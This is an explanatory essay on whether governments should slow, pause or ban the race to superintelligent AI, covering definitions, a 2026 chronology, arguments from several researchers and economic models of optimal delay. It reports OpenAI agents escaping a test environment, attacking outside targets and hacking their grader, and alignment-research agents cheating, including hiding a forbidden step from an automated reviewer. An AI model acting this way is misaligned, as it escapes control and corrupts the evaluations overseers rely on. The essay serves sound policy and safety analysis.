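# Should a government slow or halt the race to superintelligent AI, and how can a critic's position on it be read?

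## The question and its vocabulary

The debate over slowing AI is about whether governments should delay, interrupt or forbid the building of AI systems far more capable than people. For years it took place mostly among researchers and campaigners. It reached legislatures and heads of government in the autumn of 2026, after several security incidents and after the people who run the leading AI companies began to warn about their own products. Some participants want a law immediately, others want the means to pass one quickly if things go wrong, and many attack one proposal while saying little about any other. Participants also use the main terms in different senses.

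Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. The frontier moves fast. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that in March 2024 its model Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later its Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours.

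Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. People who want to restrict it draw the line in different places. A bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders covers systems that surpass human capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). His co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, refers to AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). These descriptions could cover different systems, since a program might outperform people at most tasks and still follow their instructions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, treats superintelligence as a matter of degree and wants limits on how far it exceeds people.

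Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI designing and building more capable AI. In the full form, no human takes part. Anthropic defines it as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that the technology does not exist yet and may never exist. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also uses the term for something weaker. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry. In November he said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. These statements can both be true because the first is about AI helping human developers and the second is about AI replacing them.

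### Why self-improvement might leave less time

Building a model takes engineering (writing code, running the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results). AI already does much of the engineering. Anthropic says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, though people still chose most of the goals. If AI took over the research too, a developer could put each new model to work on the next one straight away, and the main limit on progress would be the supply of computing power rather than how fast people work. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, suggests that software progress might then run ten times faster, perhaps just as very dangerous abilities appear.

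Safety work may not keep up with AI progress, because developers have to test a model, find out why it misbehaves and change how they train it, and some of that work depends on people. Anthropic uses a measure of progress based on the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Going from 12-hour tasks to tasks of a working month (about 160 hours) would take some 26 months at the old rate and 15 at the new one, so a safety team that had planned around the old rate would have eleven months less than it expected. This calculation only extends a trend, and full self-improvement could be faster still. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

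Officials are concerned about safety methods as well as time. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told the prime minister that current methods have "significant limitations". It knew of no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

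Some specialists reject the premise. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic describes a future in which the trend stalls because adding data and computing power does not produce research judgment, or because chips and electricity run short, though it thinks this unlikely. AI might also speed up safety research. In one experiment that Anthropic reports, Claude-powered agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The forecast of a shrinking margin therefore depends on capabilities speeding up more than safety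 work does, which nobody has yet measured well.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

A slowdown, which supporters often call pacing, delays more capable systems while development continues. Anthropic has just adopted a small one. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. It can still work on the next model by other means. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

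A pause stops a defined kind of development until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. The Sanders bill includes a pause that, according to Common Dreams, would stop work on advanced systems other than superintelligence until new safety regulations are in place.

A ban is a legal prohibition on a defined kind of system, with or without conditions for lifting it. The same bill also contains a ban, which would outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A legislator could vote for the pause and against the ban without contradiction. "Halt" is the general word for either a pause or a ban.

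Some people who fear self-improving AI ask only for a slowdown. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin attributes this to fatalism in the industry. On this view, somebody will invent the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most anyone can do is slow development while safeguards catch up. Amodei said explicitly in September that pacing does not mean halting model training.

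Public figures and the press are much less careful with the words. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He called this a delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) called it a six-week pause, while noting that smaller-scale research continued. Common Dreams wrote that the company was "halting development of its most advanced AI models". "Delay" and "pause" are defensible, because Anthropic held back one training run until a target date and continued other work. "Halting development" is wrong, and a reader who saw only that phrase would think Amodei had adopted a position he rejected in the essay announcing the delay.

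### Now, later and never

People debating a halt often fail to separate three questions: whether a government should act now, whether it should prepare the power to act, and whether it should ever act.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a government should slow or halt the race. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international slowdown with China. The pause he proposes is conditional. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

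A government can build the power to slow or halt AI development without using it, so preparation is a separate question. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but speaks for himself in the paper. Anthropic wants a temporary slowdown or pause to be an available option, and says a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what condition lifts it, and who decides disputes. The podcaster Wiblin wants many people to draft laws now for the weeks after a "warning shot", an AI incident shocking enough to change what Congress will accept. He also wants a slowdown already, so he doesn't treat preparing as a substitute for acting. Someone else might support drafting the laws while hoping they are never needed.

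A person who says that a government should never halt AI development makes a claim about every possible circumstance, so a single circumstance that would justify a halt refutes it. Anyone who accepts "never" must also accept "not now", but a person can accept "not now" alone, because it is a claim only about present circumstances. For example, someone can oppose every bill before Congress this year and support a halt in 2028 because their view of the facts has changed, even if their principles have not. In ordinary speech, "never" often means something looser, such as "in no situation I expect to see". To refute that claim, a critic has to describe a circumstance that could plausibly come about, not just an imaginary one.

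Amodei's own answers have differed widely. He wrote this September that the idea of pausing or slowing AI in 2023 "made little sense back then", because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now asks for a slowdown but still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives as one reason his belief that AI can be built safely. He adds in the same sentence that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". He therefore accepts that stopping would be right in at least one circumstance, but his statement is only about what one company would do. It is compatible with the view that a developer should stop in that situation but a government should not force it to.

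### Two kinds of critic

"Critic" may mean a critic of the AI companies or a critic of proposals to slow them down, and readers can't infer from either label what the person thinks of a halt.

Sanders, a critic of the companies, wants a ban. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* calls him one of the foremost AI "skeptics" in Congress. The word is odd here because he thinks the technology may become powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. Riedl is a sceptic in the more usual sense, since he doubts what the companies claim about self-improvement. His remark about hype doesn't show whether he supports a halt. He might think one pointless, or he might favour restrictions for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

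Critics of slowdown proposals divide just as sharply. By Wiblin's account, President Trump strongly opposes pacing and any binding AI regulation. Lifland and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticise Amodei's plan for doing too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car but offers only to slow down slightly. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate a self-improvement takeoff from the critical level of capability, in which case six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. The headline "critics attack Anthropic's slowdown plan" would accurately describe both Häggström and someone who wanted no slowdown at all.

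### Chronology

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 22 October 2025: The same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.
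- June 2026: Anthropic published its evidence that AI was speeding up AI development, and asked for the option of a verifiable slowdown or pause.
- July 2026: A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident that Martin counts among the causes of the autumn's alarm.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, by Martin's account.
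- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence, which would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett reports.
- Late September 2026: OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, which Amodei credits with advocating steps similar to his own proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies.
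- 30 November 2026: The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" through the G20, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei proposed five principles for AI legislation, and within hours OpenAI's leaders proposed evolving limits on superintelligence, as UA.News reports.
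- 2 December 2026: Sanders told the Senate that AI is a "national emergency", which only the president has the power to declare, as Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out, and he plans to bring his bill back in January.

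## How extra time could make superintelligence safer

People who want to slow AI down for safety's sake usually reason in four steps, and each step needs something extra to be true.

1. AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to understand and control them. Rapid progress alone doesn't establish this. Capabilities have to grow faster than safety methods improve.
2. If people lose control of a very capable system, they may be unable to undo the damage. This needs a reason to think that such a failure would differ from today's failures, which developers notice and fix.
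3. A delay gives protective work time to catch up. There has to be useful work that researchers can do without the more capable systems, and somebody has to do it.
4. A delay therefore lowers the overall risk. This follows only if waiting doesn't create bigger dangers, for example by handing the lead to a less careful rival.

The claim most open to dispute is that protective work would catch up. Suppose that dangerous capabilities are two years away at the present pace and the necessary safety work will take three, so it finishes a year late. If a slowdown halves the speed of capability progress, the dangerous capabilities take four years, and safety work that continues at full speed finishes a year early. But if safety researchers need each new model to make progress, the slowdown might halve their speed too. Their work would then take six years and finish two years late. These invented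 numbers illustrate why a slowdown has to hold back dangerous capabilities more than it holds back protection.

### Amodei's two reasons

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, he wrote, this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

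The second is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries about a more capable swarm that is just as misaligned, meaning just as inclined to pursue aims its developers didn't intend. He thinks that within six to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Agents reached outside systems in several other incidents in 2026, including at Anthropic, though Amodei calls those less severe.

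He needs both reasons, because fast progress would not call for a delay if people controlled the systems well, and there would be plenty of time to fix badly controlled systems if they hardly improved. The estimate of six to 12 months is weaker than the rest of the argument because he presents it as his own worry and shows no calculation.

### Is capability outrunning control?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, introduces an unusually detailed index of how much of the company's research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The two levels just below full autonomy are "collaborates" and "leads". When AI collaborates, it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. When it leads,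 it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains.

Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorting them into a tree of 542 task types, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI contribution, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In August it collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

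The rise is striking, but Claude models did the rating, and a rater may share the blind spots of the system it rates. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both this risk and the lack of a standard method that would let other companies produce comparable figures. The jump from 1% to 26% also doesn't show how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, because it measures who leads the work rather than how fast the work goes. If AI already collaborates on most tasks, a modest gain in reliability can move many of them into the "leads" category at once.

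The post also gives figures on control. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed finished work and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of their bad behaviour, and the figures don't show which. They do show that Anthropic already relies mainly on AI to watch AI, so its control over its agents depends on how well the monitors work.

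Economists have asked whether AI-led research could keep speeding up by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute held fixed. Their baseline model contains two feedback loops. In one, the algorithms that researchers already have affect how easily they find better ones, which usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

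$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency (a higher value means a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of capability), *Ȧ* is the rate at which efficiency improves, and *C* is the capability of the AI. As a made-up example, if the first term is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%, then the total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.8. Because this is below 1, the growth rate of efficiency falls as the algorithms get better, unless somebody adds people or chips. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.8% rose to 1.3%, the total would be 1.05 and progress would speed up without more people or chips.

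When Cunningham and colleagues put real data into the model, they found that the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported gains among engineers imply around 9% since coding agents came out. On this estimate the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They call the calculation rough and stress how uncertain the data and model are. The loop could also weaken as AI improves, if a shortage of human judgment, chips or good data slowed the research.

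This is evidence against a runaway process today. It is much weaker evidence against delay, because companies keep adding chips and staff, and capability can grow very quickly without a self-sustaining loop. The case for delay depends on whether control keeps up with capability, and there is no index for control comparable to the capabilities index.

Some people deny that control lags behind at all. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that alignment research had progressed a lot, since developers had learned to turn uncontrollable language models into helpful and harmless assistants by training them on human feedback. She also thought developers have a big advantage over parents and animal trainers, because they can read and change every part of a neural network. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the network in whatever direction improves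 its score. In her view, this process would detect a secret murder plot and almost surely weaken it, because plotting doesn't help a model earn good feedback.

On the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, described a case that suggests a limit to this argument. In around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind model trained mostly to answer factual questions, which was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When the team trained it to write poetry as well, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote horrible racist poems. The developers had full access to the network throughout, but gradient descent corrects the behaviour that comes up in training, and racist verse had not come up. Belrose's argument is therefore stronger for familiar situations than for the unfamiliar ones that a superintelligent system would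 meet.

### Failures that nobody can undo

Irving also points out that a developer whose capability experiment goes badly gets a weak model and tries again, but there may be no second attempt if alignment fails badly enough. He expects a "phase shift" when models overtake the people who supervise them, and all the evidence that companies now have comes from models that haven't reached that point.

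Belrose opposes a pause but agrees with part of this. She wrote that if AI improved in a sudden leap, people would probably be unable to correct its misbehaviour, because the new system would be much smarter than them and all their trusted AIs combined. But she thinks a leap is unlikely by default. She expects each system to be only modestly more powerful than the last, so people can use well-tested AI from one generation to help align the next.

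The botnet in Amodei's example would not by itself be an irreversible disaster. Hundreds of billions of dollars is an enormous loss, but societies recover from losses of that size and learn from them. If failures stayed on that scale, delay would have to be weighed like any other way of preventing expensive accidents. But Amodei also says the damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful without guardrails, and the argument for delay depends on that claim.

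Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy, said in a 2025 debate hosted by Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, that he had not seen persuasive evidence of how, mechanically, AI would cause human extinction. He also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to threaten the US government. The Hugging Face attack has since weakened the second point, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and being careful about what to release doesn't protect against a system that escapes before release.

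The first point is harder to settle, because people could learn little from a failure that nobody could undo. Supporters of delay therefore have to rely on argument and on small incidents that look like early versions of a large one. Someone who finds their scenario unlikely may still think it justifies waiting a year or two, depending on what would be lost by waiting.

### What developers would do with the time

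Amodei thinks extra time would have achieved little in 2023, but he calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He would use the time for more disciplined operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and longer testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

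Extra time can also help without any new discovery. Irving describes a pause of at least a few months just before a company trains a really dangerous model. The company could move people and computers from capabilities to safety. It could also adopt safer algorithms that run two to ten times slower. That slowdown would be crippling in a race but might be tolerable while everyone was waiting.

Companies could do some of this now. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% counting only AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and says that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Even so, it could double the 6% by moving to safety about one-sixteenth of the computing power that its other research uses. If safety researchers lacked only computing power,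 they would need a larger share of it rather than a slowdown. Delay helps with work that more chips can't speed up, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use or getting independent experts to agree on what a test result means.

A fixed delay also assumes that the problem has a solution within reach. In his November essay, Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would find out in time if it couldn't. Irving's view is somewhere between theirs. He says the leading companies all plan to train models to have good character, have models help supervise other models, and monitor them closely.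 He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will.

The disagreement affects what kind of delay makes sense. If companies have roughly the right methods and need to apply them more carefully, one or two years might be enough. If nobody has the right methods, a fixed-length slowdown might end with the problem still unsolved, so someone who expects that outcome has more reason to want a halt that lasts until researchers meet some condition.

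### Does safety research need frontier models?

Belrose's main objection to a pause is that it would lower the quality of safety research. Nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, she argues, so researchers need to try an idea, see what happens and correct it. A pause would confine them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model when she was writing. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well, so researchers would have little left to learn from it.

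In support, Belrose points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran the occasional toy experiment. She thinks this work revealed very little about how to align powerful AI and may have spread misleading ideas. She expects a pause to bring another research "winter", in which plausible but false speculation becomes orthodoxy because nobody can test it.

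Her historical comparison is imperfect because researchers in a pause would keep the models that already exist, while the researchers of 2019 had no capable models. It is also unclear whether the early theory failed because there were no models to test it on, as she believes, or because the problem is very hard, in which case better models might not have helped.

Her other premise is weaker now. She found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned, but it would be difficult to say the same of models whose agents hack outside companies during a test. Researchers now have plenty of misbehaviour to study, which is what Amodei's remark about the gold mine refers to. Her point about trial and error also gives some support to a slowdown. If safety depends on correcting each generation before the next one arrives, longer gaps between generations allow more corrections. The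 same point still counts against a long pause, because researchers would eventually run out of new things to learn from old models.

Ball made a narrower objection, to a proposed ban that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely. He said that nobody can work out whether such a system is safe by speculating about it, and that researchers have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a constrained setting. If he is right, the ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence that could justify lifting it, unless the government exempted a chosen group. Ball thinks such a group would have a dangerous monopoly.

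His opponent, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, replied that other industries must show that a product is safe before selling it. He said that a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years to get permission to start building a nuclear reactor. The example is apt because the calculation comes before construction. But reactor engineers can calculate that risk because they understand the physics of reactors, and Irving says that understanding of how the companies' alignment methods work together is "very weak". If regulators demanded such a calculation from an AI company today, the company would not know how to do it.

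Irving accepts much of Ball's premise. He thinks experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence from below. But he sees this as a reason to slow down, because building superintelligence might go irreversibly wrong. His new research organisation, Resolution, plans to use mathematical models and scaled-down experiments that reproduce the problems of supervising something smarter than its supervisor. If it showed that one family of algorithms fails against a particular obstacle, companies would know to abandon that family, even without a proof that any whole system is safe. Belrose would see this as a return to the theory that disappointed her before 2020. One difference is that AI can now propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs.

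Whether safety research continues also depends on the design of the slowdown. Belrose feared that governments would make safety researchers seek approval for any work that might also improve capabilities, and that this would slow them down as drug regulation slows medical research. Her concern is reasonable because the same technique often serves both purposes. Training on human feedback, for example, made models both safer and more useful. Unlike a rule against "AI research", a rule that delayed the training of larger models but did not restrict experiments on existing ones would avoid most of this problem.

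### Handing the safety work to AI

More capable models might bring protections sooner, as well as dangers. If they do, delaying these models also means waiting longer for the best safety researchers available. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much safety research AI agents can already do.

The experimenters picked ten kinds of misbehaviour that researchers can measure with public benchmarks, including deception, flattering the user's opinions and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each one in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model with it for about half an hour on one chip, and send the result to a separate evaluator. It could see the other agents' methods and scores and build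 on them. It never saw the test questions, and the experimenters kept one benchmark for each problem secret from the agents altogether.

On all ten problems, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven problems they covered, the best AI method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

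Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the people had no chance to test and revise their ideas, and the AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 monitored runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

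The results suggest that a slowdown would not stop this kind of research. Opus 4.8 already exists, and a company that held back its next model could run many more copies of the current one on safety problems. A better model would presumably be a better researcher, so waiting would still slow this research somewhat. But the experiment gives no sign that current agents have run out of useful work.

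However, it covers only problems that have a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could go wrong with the others. For many important alignment tasks, people find it hard to tell a good answer from a bad one. AI agents might produce safety research that looks compelling but contains serious errors that neither they nor their human supervisors spot. The developer would then build the next system falsely confident that it was safe. This could happen even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage anything. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this danger. They caught agents cheating in a setting where cheating is fairly easy to detect, but the same behaviour would be much harder to catch in an open-ended argument about whether a superintelligent system will stay under control.

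More capable models would therefore help most with safety work that people can score. On other safety work, they might produce convincing results faster than anyone could check them. If checking becomes the bottleneck, a delay helps in a way that a better model cannot, provided that companies use the time to have people examine the agents' work.

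## What delay costs and when it is worth the cost

A delay can make superintelligence safer and still do more harm than good. Most obviously, if superintelligence would cure diseases that doctors can't, some people who die of them during the delay might otherwise have been cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it could also reverse ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of a world population of eight billion.

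Delay also postpones economic gains. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises annual growth in consumption per person from 2%, the long-run American rate, to 10%. At those rates, a one-year delay would leave people about 8% poorer than they would otherwise be, for as long as the fast growth lasted.

Other dangers continue while AI is delayed. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most threats to humanity's survival, including future ones from synthetic biology. On this view, delay tends to lower total risk if AI is the main danger and to raise it if the other dangers together are greater. Bostrom adds that a pause gives people more time to misuse existing AI while there are no better systems to help defend against it.

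The size of these losses depends on what a government restricts. If it halted only the training of larger models, researchers could still use existing ones to help develop drugs. Some of the losses are temporary, since a country could still get rich a year later, but the deaths that faster progress would have prevented are permanent.

### When another year stops being worth it

The basic rule is to keep delaying as long as another year lowers the chance of catastrophe by enough to outweigh the harm done by waiting. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and the simplest is the share of living people who die.

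As an illustration with invented risk figures, suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that safety work reduces this chance over time. After a delay of *t* years, the risk is

$$R(t) = 0.10\,e^{-0.2t}$$

Suppose also that each year of delay costs the lives of 0.8% of living people. The first year of waiting cuts the risk from 10% to about 8.2%, which is a good trade. The sixth year cuts it by less than 0.7 percentage points, which is a bad one. The best moment to stop is when the risk is falling at exactly 0.8 points a year:

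$$0.02\,e^{-0.2t} = 0.008, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 2.5}{0.2} \approx 4.6 \text{ years}$$

By then the risk has fallen to 4%, and about 3.7% of people have died while waiting. The expected loss is 7.7% of living people, compared with 10% for an immediate launch.

If the risk fell at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the best delay would be about 2.2 years. Slower safety progress shortens the best delay because each year of waiting achieves less. If the starting risk were 2% and fell at the original rate, the best choice would be not to delay, since even the first year would reduce the risk by less than 0.4 percentage points.

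The example assumes that a death from disease counts the same as a death in an AI catastrophe, that researchers use the delay well enough for the risk to keep falling, and that superintelligence would prevent all the ordinary deaths. If it prevented only half of them, the loss from a year's delay would be 0.4% and the best wait would be about eight years.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, used similar reasoning and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could become a rational gamble for humanity. He found it worrying that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk. They would weigh the risk against their own deaths, which are fairly close, while humanity as a whole has a much longer future to lose.

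### Getting richer at the risk of extinction

Jones asks whether a society should use an AI that makes people much richer but might kill them all. In his first model, running the AI for *T* years multiplies consumption per person by $e^{gT}$, and humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$. Here *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. The society should stop when consumption reaches the level *c\** at which

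$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}, \qquad v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

The function *u(c)* is the wellbeing, or utility, a person gets from consuming *c*, and *u′(c)* is the extra utility from consuming slightly more. The ratio *v(c)* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000 a year.

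As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, so at some point the risk from AI outweighs the benefit of more growth. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1% a year, *g/δ* is 10. This is above the current *v* of 6, so the society should run the AI until *v* reaches 10. If the risk is 2% a year, *g/δ* is only 5, so the society should shut the AI down immediately.

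How long people should run the AI in the first case depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility), which Jones measures with *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. Jones made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%, so these results show how sensitive the answer is to *γ* and are not predictions.

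Curvature matters so much because utility has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With *γ* at 2 and today's average American consumption counted as 1, Jones's figures make utility equal to 7 − 1/*c*. An average American has a utility of 6, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. It would be foolish to risk losing all of that for a gain of at most 1 unless the risk was small.

His second model allows AI to lengthen lives as well. The danger is now a single risk that people run when they first use the technology, and they should accept it if it is below

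$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U(g_0, m_0)}{U(g_{AI}, m_{AI})}$$

In this equation, *U* is the total wellbeing of society over time and *m* is the yearly death rate. The subscript 0 marks the world without AI, and the subscript AI marks the world after a successful launch. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting. In the columns where AI lengthens life, the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

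| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the model, a society with *γ* at 2 or 3 should accept far more risk for longer life than for any amount of money, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

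These figures compare using the AI with never using it, so they can't settle whether to wait. A society that would accept a 29% risk rather than go without AI forever should still prefer to wait a year if that would cut the risk to 20%. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting, and says it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further and only then apply calculations like his. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses. Houlden's original code contained an error. With the new code, according to a correction from August 2025, some pause is best in certain cases.

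### Waiting in order to learn

In Jones's model, society knows how dangerous its AI is. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suppose instead that people find out over time. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, much as schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots after finding that they harm learning. With each year that passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming.

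A sector should adopt the new technology when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left(\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(d-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right)$$

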